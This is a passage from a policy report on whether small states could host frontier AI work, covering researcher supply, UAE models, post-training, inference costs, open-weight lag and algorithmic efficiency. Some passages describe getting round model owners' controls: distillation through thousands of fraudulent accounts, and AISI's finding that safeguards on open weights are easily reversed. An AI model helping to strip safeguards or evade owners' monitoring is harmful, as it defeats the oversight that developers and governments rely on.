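DeepSeek's team is the best documented. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on the seven main papers it had published by April 2026. Only 31 worked on all seven. An earlier Hoover Institution count covered five papers and 223 authors, of whom 145 had worked on at least three. That suggests a stable team of about 150 around a core of about 30. The core may be somewhat larger, since the 31 exclude anyone who joined after the first paper.

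Other developers' technical reports give a rough comparison. The counts below are approximate.

| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | Mistral | 18 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | about 280 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | over 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | about 200 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | well over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Google | over 3,000 |

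Companies differ in whom they credit, and Google's list is very inclusive. Mistral's list is short partly because Mistral 7B was a small model, well behind the frontier. xAI is a better example of a quick start. It announced itself in July 2023 with twelve founders and released Grok 3, a model close to the frontier, in February 2025, though by then it had hired many more people.

A haven could hire some of these people, such as those who write and label training data, through contractors almost anywhere. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists data annotators separately from researchers and engineers, and from business and compliance staff. xAI reportedly had about 1,500 people writing and labelling training data in 2025, before it dismissed a third of them. A haven would need its infrastructure engineers nearby, because a cluster large enough for a run like Grok 4's would have dozens of hardware faults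 a day.

A new developer would therefore need perhaps 150 to 300 researchers and engineers, including a few dozen who have run large training jobs. Even a very small country has room for that many people, so the difficulty is persuading the right ones to come.

### Where the researchers are

The largest recent survey is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

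| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

About a quarter of the authors worked outside both countries in 2025. If the sample is representative, that is roughly 6,400 people, many times the number one developer needs. A separate count in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in China, close to Carnegie's figure.

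The survey probably misses many of the people who know how to train the largest models, because it relies on conference papers and frontier developers publish less than universities do. Google was the leading institution in the survey in 2022, but Peking University led in 2025. Companies' growing secrecy may partly explain the change.

Advocates of pooling talent outside the United States and China can overstate the supply. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers as people who "originate from or currently work in" other countries, a definition that would include a French researcher who has spent ten years at Google in California.

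Researchers who have settled in the United States seldom leave for a third country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three worked elsewhere.

### Movement in 2025 and 2026

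Carnegie's figures compare where people studied with where they work, so they include moves made many years ago. For recent moves, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from the company Zeki, which tracks AI authors and inventors outside China. The 12-month rolling average of America's net gain (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, that is a fall from about 3,900 people a year to about 310. Fortune (2026) reports from the same index that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent drop in the past year. Some recent moves may not have reached the databases yet.

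Small states have gained very little from this decline. On Zeki's measure, the UAE had a net inflow of 2.6 people a month in 2025, or about 31 over the year. Saudi Arabia gained slightly more, and Singapore had a net loss of 2.6 a month. The UAE had 3,090 AI authors and inventors, compared with 6,610 in Singapore and 220,520 in the United States.

One reason is that fewer researchers are moving between countries. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, found that international moves by people with PhDs fell 19 per cent this year, and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. But BCG's *Global talent mobility is slowing and shifting* found that arrivals of highly skilled people in general rose in 2025 in the United States, the Middle East and parts of Asia. A country can evidently attract more professionals without attracting more AI scientists.

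The same caution applies to a more favourable figure for the UAE. The website StrongYes reports that the country gained 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, second only to Luxembourg and well ahead of the United States at 1.22. That count probably includes many people who use AI in banks or government offices and have never trained a large model. A rate per member also favours small countries with many expatriates.

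### What would make them move?

A rich state could afford the salaries. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to researchers at other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, and one founder claimed an offer of $1.25 billion over four years. Paying $100 million each to 31 people, the number in DeepSeek's core, would cost $3.1 billion, about 8 per cent of the price of a gigawatt site. But Meta was mostly asking people to change jobs within California, and some still refused or left within weeks.

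Researchers also care about what they can work on. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites a 2021 study that lists professional opportunities, lifestyle, the political climate and personal relations among researchers' reasons for choosing a place. At a frontier developer, professional opportunity largely means computing power and experienced colleagues. A haven without a large cluster has trouble attracting the good researchers it needs to justify building one. If the UAE gets its gigawatt, it will have solved the computing half of this problem, though the machines are meant for OpenAI.

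Unvested shares also discourage researchers from moving. Staff at the leading American companies usually earn their shares over several years and forfeit any that haven't vested if they leave. A haven can compensate them for the loss, but shares in its own developer may never be worth anything. Families are harder to compensate, since a spouse may need a job and children may need a school. Visas could help a haven attract foreign researchers, because many wait years for permanent residence in the United States, while a small state can grant residence in weeks.

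State backing and political pressure have together led some well-known researchers to move countries. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020, when many Chinese scientists in America felt under suspicion, and the state gave him a generously funded institute. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both men had grown up in China, which already had a large AI industry, whereas few researchers have personal ties to a small haven.

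Since 2025, foreign universities have recruited US researchers whose grants the government delayed or cut. The Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026) describes moves to Finland, Britain and Australia but says nobody can quantify the overall change. These scientists mostly worked in fields that depend on public grants, such as climate and marine science. Frontier AI developers depend on private money, so grant cuts affect their staff much less.

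### Who may leave, and with what knowledge?

China has gone furthest in treating AI researchers as a national asset. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* relayed a Bloomberg report that selected founders, researchers and executives now need official approval to travel abroad. The authorities select people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, and how many the rule covers is unclear. By September, the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of key people, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel*.

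Under published rules in force since 15 September, China can also formally ban citizens from leaving if they break its rules on technology imports and exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Citizens who do something illegal abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Analysts quoted in the article think the wording leaves officials a lot of discretion. The rules make the best-known Chinese researchers harder for a haven to recruit, but they give younger ones who want an international career a reason to leave before the authorities notice them.

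The United States mostly restricts the transfer of knowledge rather than the movement of people. Its export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Published research is exempt, and BIS left deemed exports out of its 2022 licence requirements for advanced chips. Because the control on model weights is also no longer in force, these rules rarely prevent a foreign researcher from working on frontier models in California or from taking general expertise elsewhere.

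Researchers who move cannot legally take their employer's confidential files with them. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was working with Chinese firms. A researcher who moved to a haven would have to rebuild their work from memory or risk prosecution whenever they returned to the United States.

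Since October 2022, the US has also required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some left their jobs there as a result. No comparable rule covers training a model in a friendly country. BIS justified the chip rule on the grounds that such work could help weapons programmes, so it would probably need a similar argument to extend the rule to a haven.

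### The UAE's own models

The UAE has been hiring AI researchers for longer than most possible havens, and with ample state money. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B. The model led the best-known public ranking of open-weight models at the time, and generally performed between the levels of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been released six months earlier.

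Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. Falcon-180B has 180 billion weights and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly less than a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The institute used up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon, so it did not need its own data centre.

The paper describing the Falcon models has only 14 authors, and several had come to the project through LightOn, a Paris company. Three of them soon founded their own company, Adaptive ML, in Paris and New York. Abu Dhabi had assembled a good small team but could not keep all of it. The institute's later Falcon models have been much smaller than Falcon-180B.

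The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2019, has had more lasting success. It recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University, and AI World names it among the institutions outside China and the United States that stood out at NeurIPS 2025. But in 2025 it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, in addition to one in Paris. The university evidently found it useful to go where researchers already were.

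In September 2025, the university and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and other reasoning that they built by further training an open-weight model from Alibaba. They claimed that it matched much larger models, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data overlapped with the test questions and that the comparisons were unfair. The university then trained a 70-billion-weight model, K2-V2, from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, and built K2 Think V2 on it in January 2026. By the same formula, training K2-V2 took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4.

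The UAE's largest known training runs thus grew by about a third between 2023 and late 2025, while those at the frontier grew roughly 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Neither Emirati institution appears to have released a model near the frontier in 2026. Slow chip delivery is part of the explanation, since the first chips under the 2025 agreement arrived only in May 2026. Money and seven years of recruiting had not been enough on their own to keep pace with the frontier, though Abu Dhabi's researchers might have done so with more computing power.

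### If AI systems do the research

A haven might need fewer people if AI systems could do much of their work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

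Both companies were measuring themselves, and both benefit from seeming to be ahead. Even if accurate, their claims concern research done under human direction. A haven could do without many of its 150 to 300 staff before it could do without the few dozen experienced people who decide which experiments to run, who would also be the hardest to hire.

Automation would also make chips more important. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six weeks of staff work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run on a cluster of fixed size. If AI agents cut the staff work to a tenth, the project takes 4.6 weeks, which is about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments now takes up 87 per cent of the time, so the developer can speed the project up much further only by adding chips or needing fewer experiments. The agents also run on accelerators, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

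The haven's developer would also need access to the best models, which belong to the companies it wants to catch up with. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their products to build competing models, and they can close an account quickly. They may also use their newest systems internally before selling them. Access to an open-weight model would be more secure, but a developer that relied on one would be using a weaker model than its competitors. For a state like the UAE, automation would therefore replace dependence on researchers, most of whom can move if they want to, with greater dependence on chips and models that Washington and a few American companies can withhold.

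## What could a haven host short of frontier pretraining?

A state that lacks the chips and people for frontier pretraining can build on someone else's open-weight model. If a model's weights are closed, a customer can still pay for its outputs and train another model on them. Most of this work takes far less hardware than pretraining, so many more countries could host it.

### From a hundred thousand chips to eight

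Reinforcement learning can need almost as much hardware as pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference and takes most of the computing. When the American start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). xAI said it spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. In the worked example, an equal split would use half of the 195,000 chips for reinforcement learning.

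Distillation is fine-tuning a model on examples generated by another model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in four days.

The table compares these activities. For post-training, it draws on *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which describes Prime Intellect's next model. Rental costs assume $2 per chip-hour, and the smaller power figures assume 1.4 kW per chip, including surrounding equipment. The staff numbers are rough estimates, except for the author count.

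| Activity | Chips | Power | Cost | Staff | Needed from outsiders | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining, Grok 4's size | 195,000 H100-equivalents | 80–300 MW | $3–10 billion to build | 150–300 | chips, capital, experienced researchers | Epoch AI's estimate of the run, 2025 |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning, half that size | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | 40–150 MW | $1.5–5 billion to build | dozens or more | the same, and a strong base model | xAI's launch figures, July 2025 |
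| Post-training an open-weight model | 512 H200s for two months | 0.7 MW | $1.5 million to rent | 22 authors | base model, training examples | Senghaas and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Distillation into a 32-billion-weight model | 8 H100s for four days | 11 kW | $1,500 to rent, plus the examples | a few | base model, another model's output | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Inference for a worldwide service | about 870,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 GW | $26–44 billion to build | hundreds | chips, capital, a model people want | half of OpenAI's estimated fleet, December 2025 |
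| Inference on one server | 8 H200s | 11 kW | $140,000 a year to rent | one or two | published weights | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 |

Whether a haven could host an activity depends more on the activity's scale than on its type. Serving a popular model worldwide takes several times as many chips as a training run the size of Grok 4's, while a state with 1 MW to spare could host any of the three activities that need the least power.

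### What Prime Intellect did in two months

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that Z.ai had already paid to pretrain. The model has 106 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for each token. Prime Intellect fine-tuned it first on conversation and reasoning, partly with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and then on using software tools.

Reinforcement learning then covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repairs. The programming set had about 8,600 problems. A program ran the model's solutions against up to 15 tests each, using more than 4,000 isolated environments at once. For mathematics, a second model rechecked answers the automatic marker had rejected, because the marker sometimes rejected correct ones.

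All of this, including a number of trial runs, took two months on a cluster of 512 H200s. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so the earlier figures apply:

- Chip-hours: 512 × 60 × 24 ≈ 737,000
- Rent at $2 an hour: about $1.5 million
- Work done at 30 per cent utilisation: 512 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate of computing work is probably too high, because generating text uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. The rental cost doesn't include salaries or the test environments.

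Senghaas and colleagues report that the model scored 88 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, matching GLM-4.6, a Z.ai model more than three times as large. On a programming benchmark, it beat Z.ai's own post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air by 8 per cent. The company ran these tests itself, in subjects where a program can mark the answers. GLM-4.6 was also well behind the frontier. It scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 154.

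Prime Intellect therefore improved an existing model but did not reach the frontier. A haven could easily host such a project, and existing rules would barely affect it. The 512 chips have a combined TPP of 8.1 million, about two thirds of the US threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The training used less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

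### Running a trillion-weight model

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. A server still has to hold all the weights in memory, because different tokens use different parts of the model. At 16 bits each, the weights would fill 2 terabytes. Moonshot publishes most of them at 4 bits, which reduces the files to about 600 gigabytes (GB).

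A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory, enough to hold the weights but with almost no room left for the data stored for each conversation. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which makes it the smallest practical choice among Nvidia's standard machines of that generation.

If software takes another 80 GB or so, about 450 GB is left for conversations. In Kimi's published design, each token of a conversation takes about 70 kilobytes:

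- Chats of 10,000 tokens: 0.7 GB each, so about 640 at once
- Coding agents with 100,000 tokens each: 7 GB each, so about 64 at once

Memory speed limits each conversation to about 37 tokens a second at that load. Real systems might reach a third to half of that, still faster than most people read. If one user in 50 is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, the server could support about 32,000 people. In practice it would probably support fewer, because it must also process each new question and some conversations run long.

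Smaller machines can run some capable models for one person or a small office. Meta says its open-weight model Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers (News, *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). A government searching for large data centres is unlikely to find machines like these.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

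The leading models are still closed. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released flagships in November 2026 without publishing their weights, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) shows. In the Arena ranking, which is based on users' votes between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points late that month. The highest-ranked Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Despite the 21-place gap, users would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's only about 56 per cent of the time, on the usual formula for such scores.

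Most analysts measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had measured about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the research organisation METR and found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figures, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

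The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for skills relevant to cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks, where one attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

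AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's own cyber index, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures do not establish whether the lag is shrinking or growing.

All these estimates could be too low for practical work. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the usual tests give models only simple tools and a fixed token budget, rather than the software people use them in. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber work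 when it came out, but rated it significantly below the best closed American models.

### What the host gets without training anything

A state that trains no models can run open ones and offer its residents and customers capabilities that were at the frontier about half a year earlier. It needs only servers, electricity and a few engineers, and it gets each improvement when a foreign company releases one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

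The price is often lower too. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so its cost isn't directly comparable.

These capabilities already matter for security. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A six-month lag would do little to reassure a government worried about such attacks.

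### Will companies keep publishing weights?

The host has no control over the supply of new models. It depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, which publish weights when it suits their business. Alibaba became known for its open models but kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Meta argued for openness in 2024 and later turned to closed models. It then released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, within days of two stronger closed models. Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved towards open models after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded.

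More capable models may also be harder to publish responsibly. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the model's weights while it finished safety work. The delay was short, since Epoch listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by October, but a developer that found a more serious danger could decide not to publish the weights at all.

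Governments could also restrict open models. Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Beijing may matter more, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. It already restricts its researchers' travel and could restrict the export of their work too.

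Even developers willing to publish their weights may fall further behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax together. The US rule of November 2026 widens this gap by restricting the foreign data centres that Chinese developers rent. American chip policy would therefore affect a country that relied on Chinese weights, even if that country imported no chips.

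The same weights are also worth more to an owner with more chips. Models get further on AISI's simulated networks when they can use more tokens, and the institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt. One H200 server can run about 64 long coding sessions at once, while OpenAI's inference fleet of late 2025 could have run very roughly 100,000 times as many. Demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a small host may find it expensive to narrow the gap.

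A haven that lost its suppliers would still have the last good published model, because publication cannot be undone. It could improve that model by post-training, but it would gradually fall behind.

### Distillation and closed models

Developers in a haven could also try to train their models on the outputs of models whose weights are not public. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training on the results. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both companies are accusing competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

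Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as in the R1 example. At Anthropic's current price of $40 per million output tokens for its newest flagship, that much text would cost about $4 million.

It is uncertain how much distillation helps. Epoch's best guess is that it lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. Smaller new models lose more of the original's ability. Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME after training on R1's output, not far below R1's 79.8 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning.

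The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and sends customers only the model's answers. It can monitor requests, block some of them, ban users, raise the price or withdraw the model, and its home government can order it to do so. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than its public counterpart, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. A business in a haven that relies on a closed model is still subject to the owner's rules, whatever local law permits.

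Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, gets around part of this control. The owner can close the account to stop further copying, but cannot take back the answers or the model trained on them. The best defence may be to withhold the strongest models from the general public, but this would also deprive honest customers of them.

### Which rules each activity would undermine

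A haven that hosts inference undermines other states' rules on how models are used. A strict state might forbid services that make sexual images of real people, or require developers to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. A company in a haven could run an open-weight model without such limits and sell access over the internet. AISI says that developers' safeguards are often easy to reverse once others hold the weights, and that monitoring and banning users no longer work. The strict state could still block the site, stop payments to it and prosecute its own residents for what they do with the model.

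A deployment haven adds little for a single user, who can run the same model on a server or desktop at home. It matters more to a business that wants to advertise, take payments and rent thousands of chips openly. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how a state could require legal checks when a customer's data and algorithms arrive at a data centre. A haven would attract such businesses by not requiring these checks.

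Post-training undermines rules on testing. If a strict state makes developers test a model before release, someone in a haven can train it further and produce a model that nobody has tested. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute will usually not cover this further training. Distillation also undermines testing rules, and it weakens rules on access, including limits on who may buy a powerful closed model, because it turns temporary access into a copy that the owner cannot switch off.

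Limits on capability itself are much harder for a small state to defeat. Pretraining in a haven would get around them, and so might reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, if the haven had a strong enough base model. Both need roughly a hundred thousand chips, which few states can get. The three activities that need fewer chips mostly spread or refine capabilities that already exist elsewhere. If the United States and China both stopped their developers from training stronger models, a deployment haven could keep ignoring rules on use, but it would soon have no better models to offer.

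## How soon do falling costs bring older frontier capability within reach?

A state that cannot get a hundred thousand chips may only have to wait, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost about $5, as Pilz, Heim and Brown report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

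### Cheaper chips and better methods

Pilz and colleagues divide the fall in cost into gains in hardware price performance and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Hardware price performance is the number of computing operations a dollar buys, which analysts measure by dividing a chip's speed by its price. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a model achieves with a given number of operations. Analysts usually measure it by how much less compute each new model needed to reach a fixed score.

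Between 2006 and 2021, the price performance of AI accelerators doubled about every two years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar rate, 1.5-fold a year, for computing hardware in general over six decades. Someone who rents chips may not see this gain every year, because heavy demand can raise rental prices, as it did in early 2026.

Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than hardware costs have fallen. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that, despite the name, much of the gain comes from better training data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. A state with a fixed stock of chips benefits only from these efficiency gains, since cheaper hardware helps it only when it buys more.

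### Rival estimates

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared.

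Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. Their average values give exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year. The answer depends heavily on which Llama models they use: Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Their full range is 1 to 50.

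*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's analyst took models from 2023 to 2025, found the least compute any had so far used to reach each score on a general index, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

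Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a decline of about threefold a year. This is a fall in the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them.

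| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | training, many benchmarks |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 200 (around a best guess of 20) | cheapest model to reach each score |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | one researcher's guess for all training |
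| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | | running models |

The disagreement has not narrowed much since. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pooled four estimates, focusing mainly on the cost of running models, and got a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. He notes that his sources differ by an order of magnitude.

### Why they disagree

Some of the difference comes from what the analysts set out to measure. MIRI's analyst wanted to know how fast followers catch up, so he counted models that had learned from the output of stronger ones. *Rosetta Stone* tried to exclude such models. MIRI's definition fits a haven better, provided that developers there can access the stronger models.

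MIRI's method is also biased because it selects the model trained with the least compute at each score, so any model whose compute Epoch has underestimated will tend to set the trend. Inefficient early models also distort the trend. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. At that level the data imply that the compute required falls 30,000-fold each year, which is implausible because methods did not improve tenfold in a week. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model cuts the weighted average annual fall from nearly 60-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, according to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

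Benchmarks are another problem for all these estimates, because developers train newer models for kinds of test that older models were not trained for. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer, so estimates that count only training can understate their cost.

The 60-fold figure therefore looks too high. Threefold is probably too low for a follower in 2026, because it leaves out post-training and copying. The calculation below uses threefold, sixfold and 16-fold.

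### A one-megawatt cluster and Grok 4

Take a 1 MW cluster of 750 H100s, just below the size at which a foreign data centre needs a US licence to serve Chinese companies. Renting it for 100 days costs $3.6 million and yields about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as a data centre at that threshold:

- Gap to a run of Grok 4's size: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 260
- Years until the gap closes: log 260 ÷ log (yearly fall)

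The table gives the result for this cluster and three others, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Cluster | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, one server | 9.2 years | 5.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 750 H100s | 5.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

On these figures, a megawatt would become enough to train a model as good as Grok 4 sometime between mid-2027 and mid-2030. A state that could collect 10,000 chips would become able to train one sometime between mid-2026 and early 2028. The top row is the least realistic, since a single server has too little memory to train a very large model efficiently.

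The table holds the number of chips fixed. If the developer's budget is fixed instead and hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, the times for the 750-chip case fall to 3.7, 2.5 and 1.7 years. A Chinese customer that wanted to stay below the American licence threshold would not benefit from cheaper hardware, because the threshold limits computing power, whatever the chips cost.

Downloading an open-weight model is much quicker than waiting for costs to fall. The length of that wait matters mostly for capabilities found only in closed-weight models, or if companies or governments stop the release of weights in the future.

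### Do small runs gain as much as large ones?

The calculation assumes that improvements found at the frontier help a run 260 times smaller just as much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then removed known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements, including some taken from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

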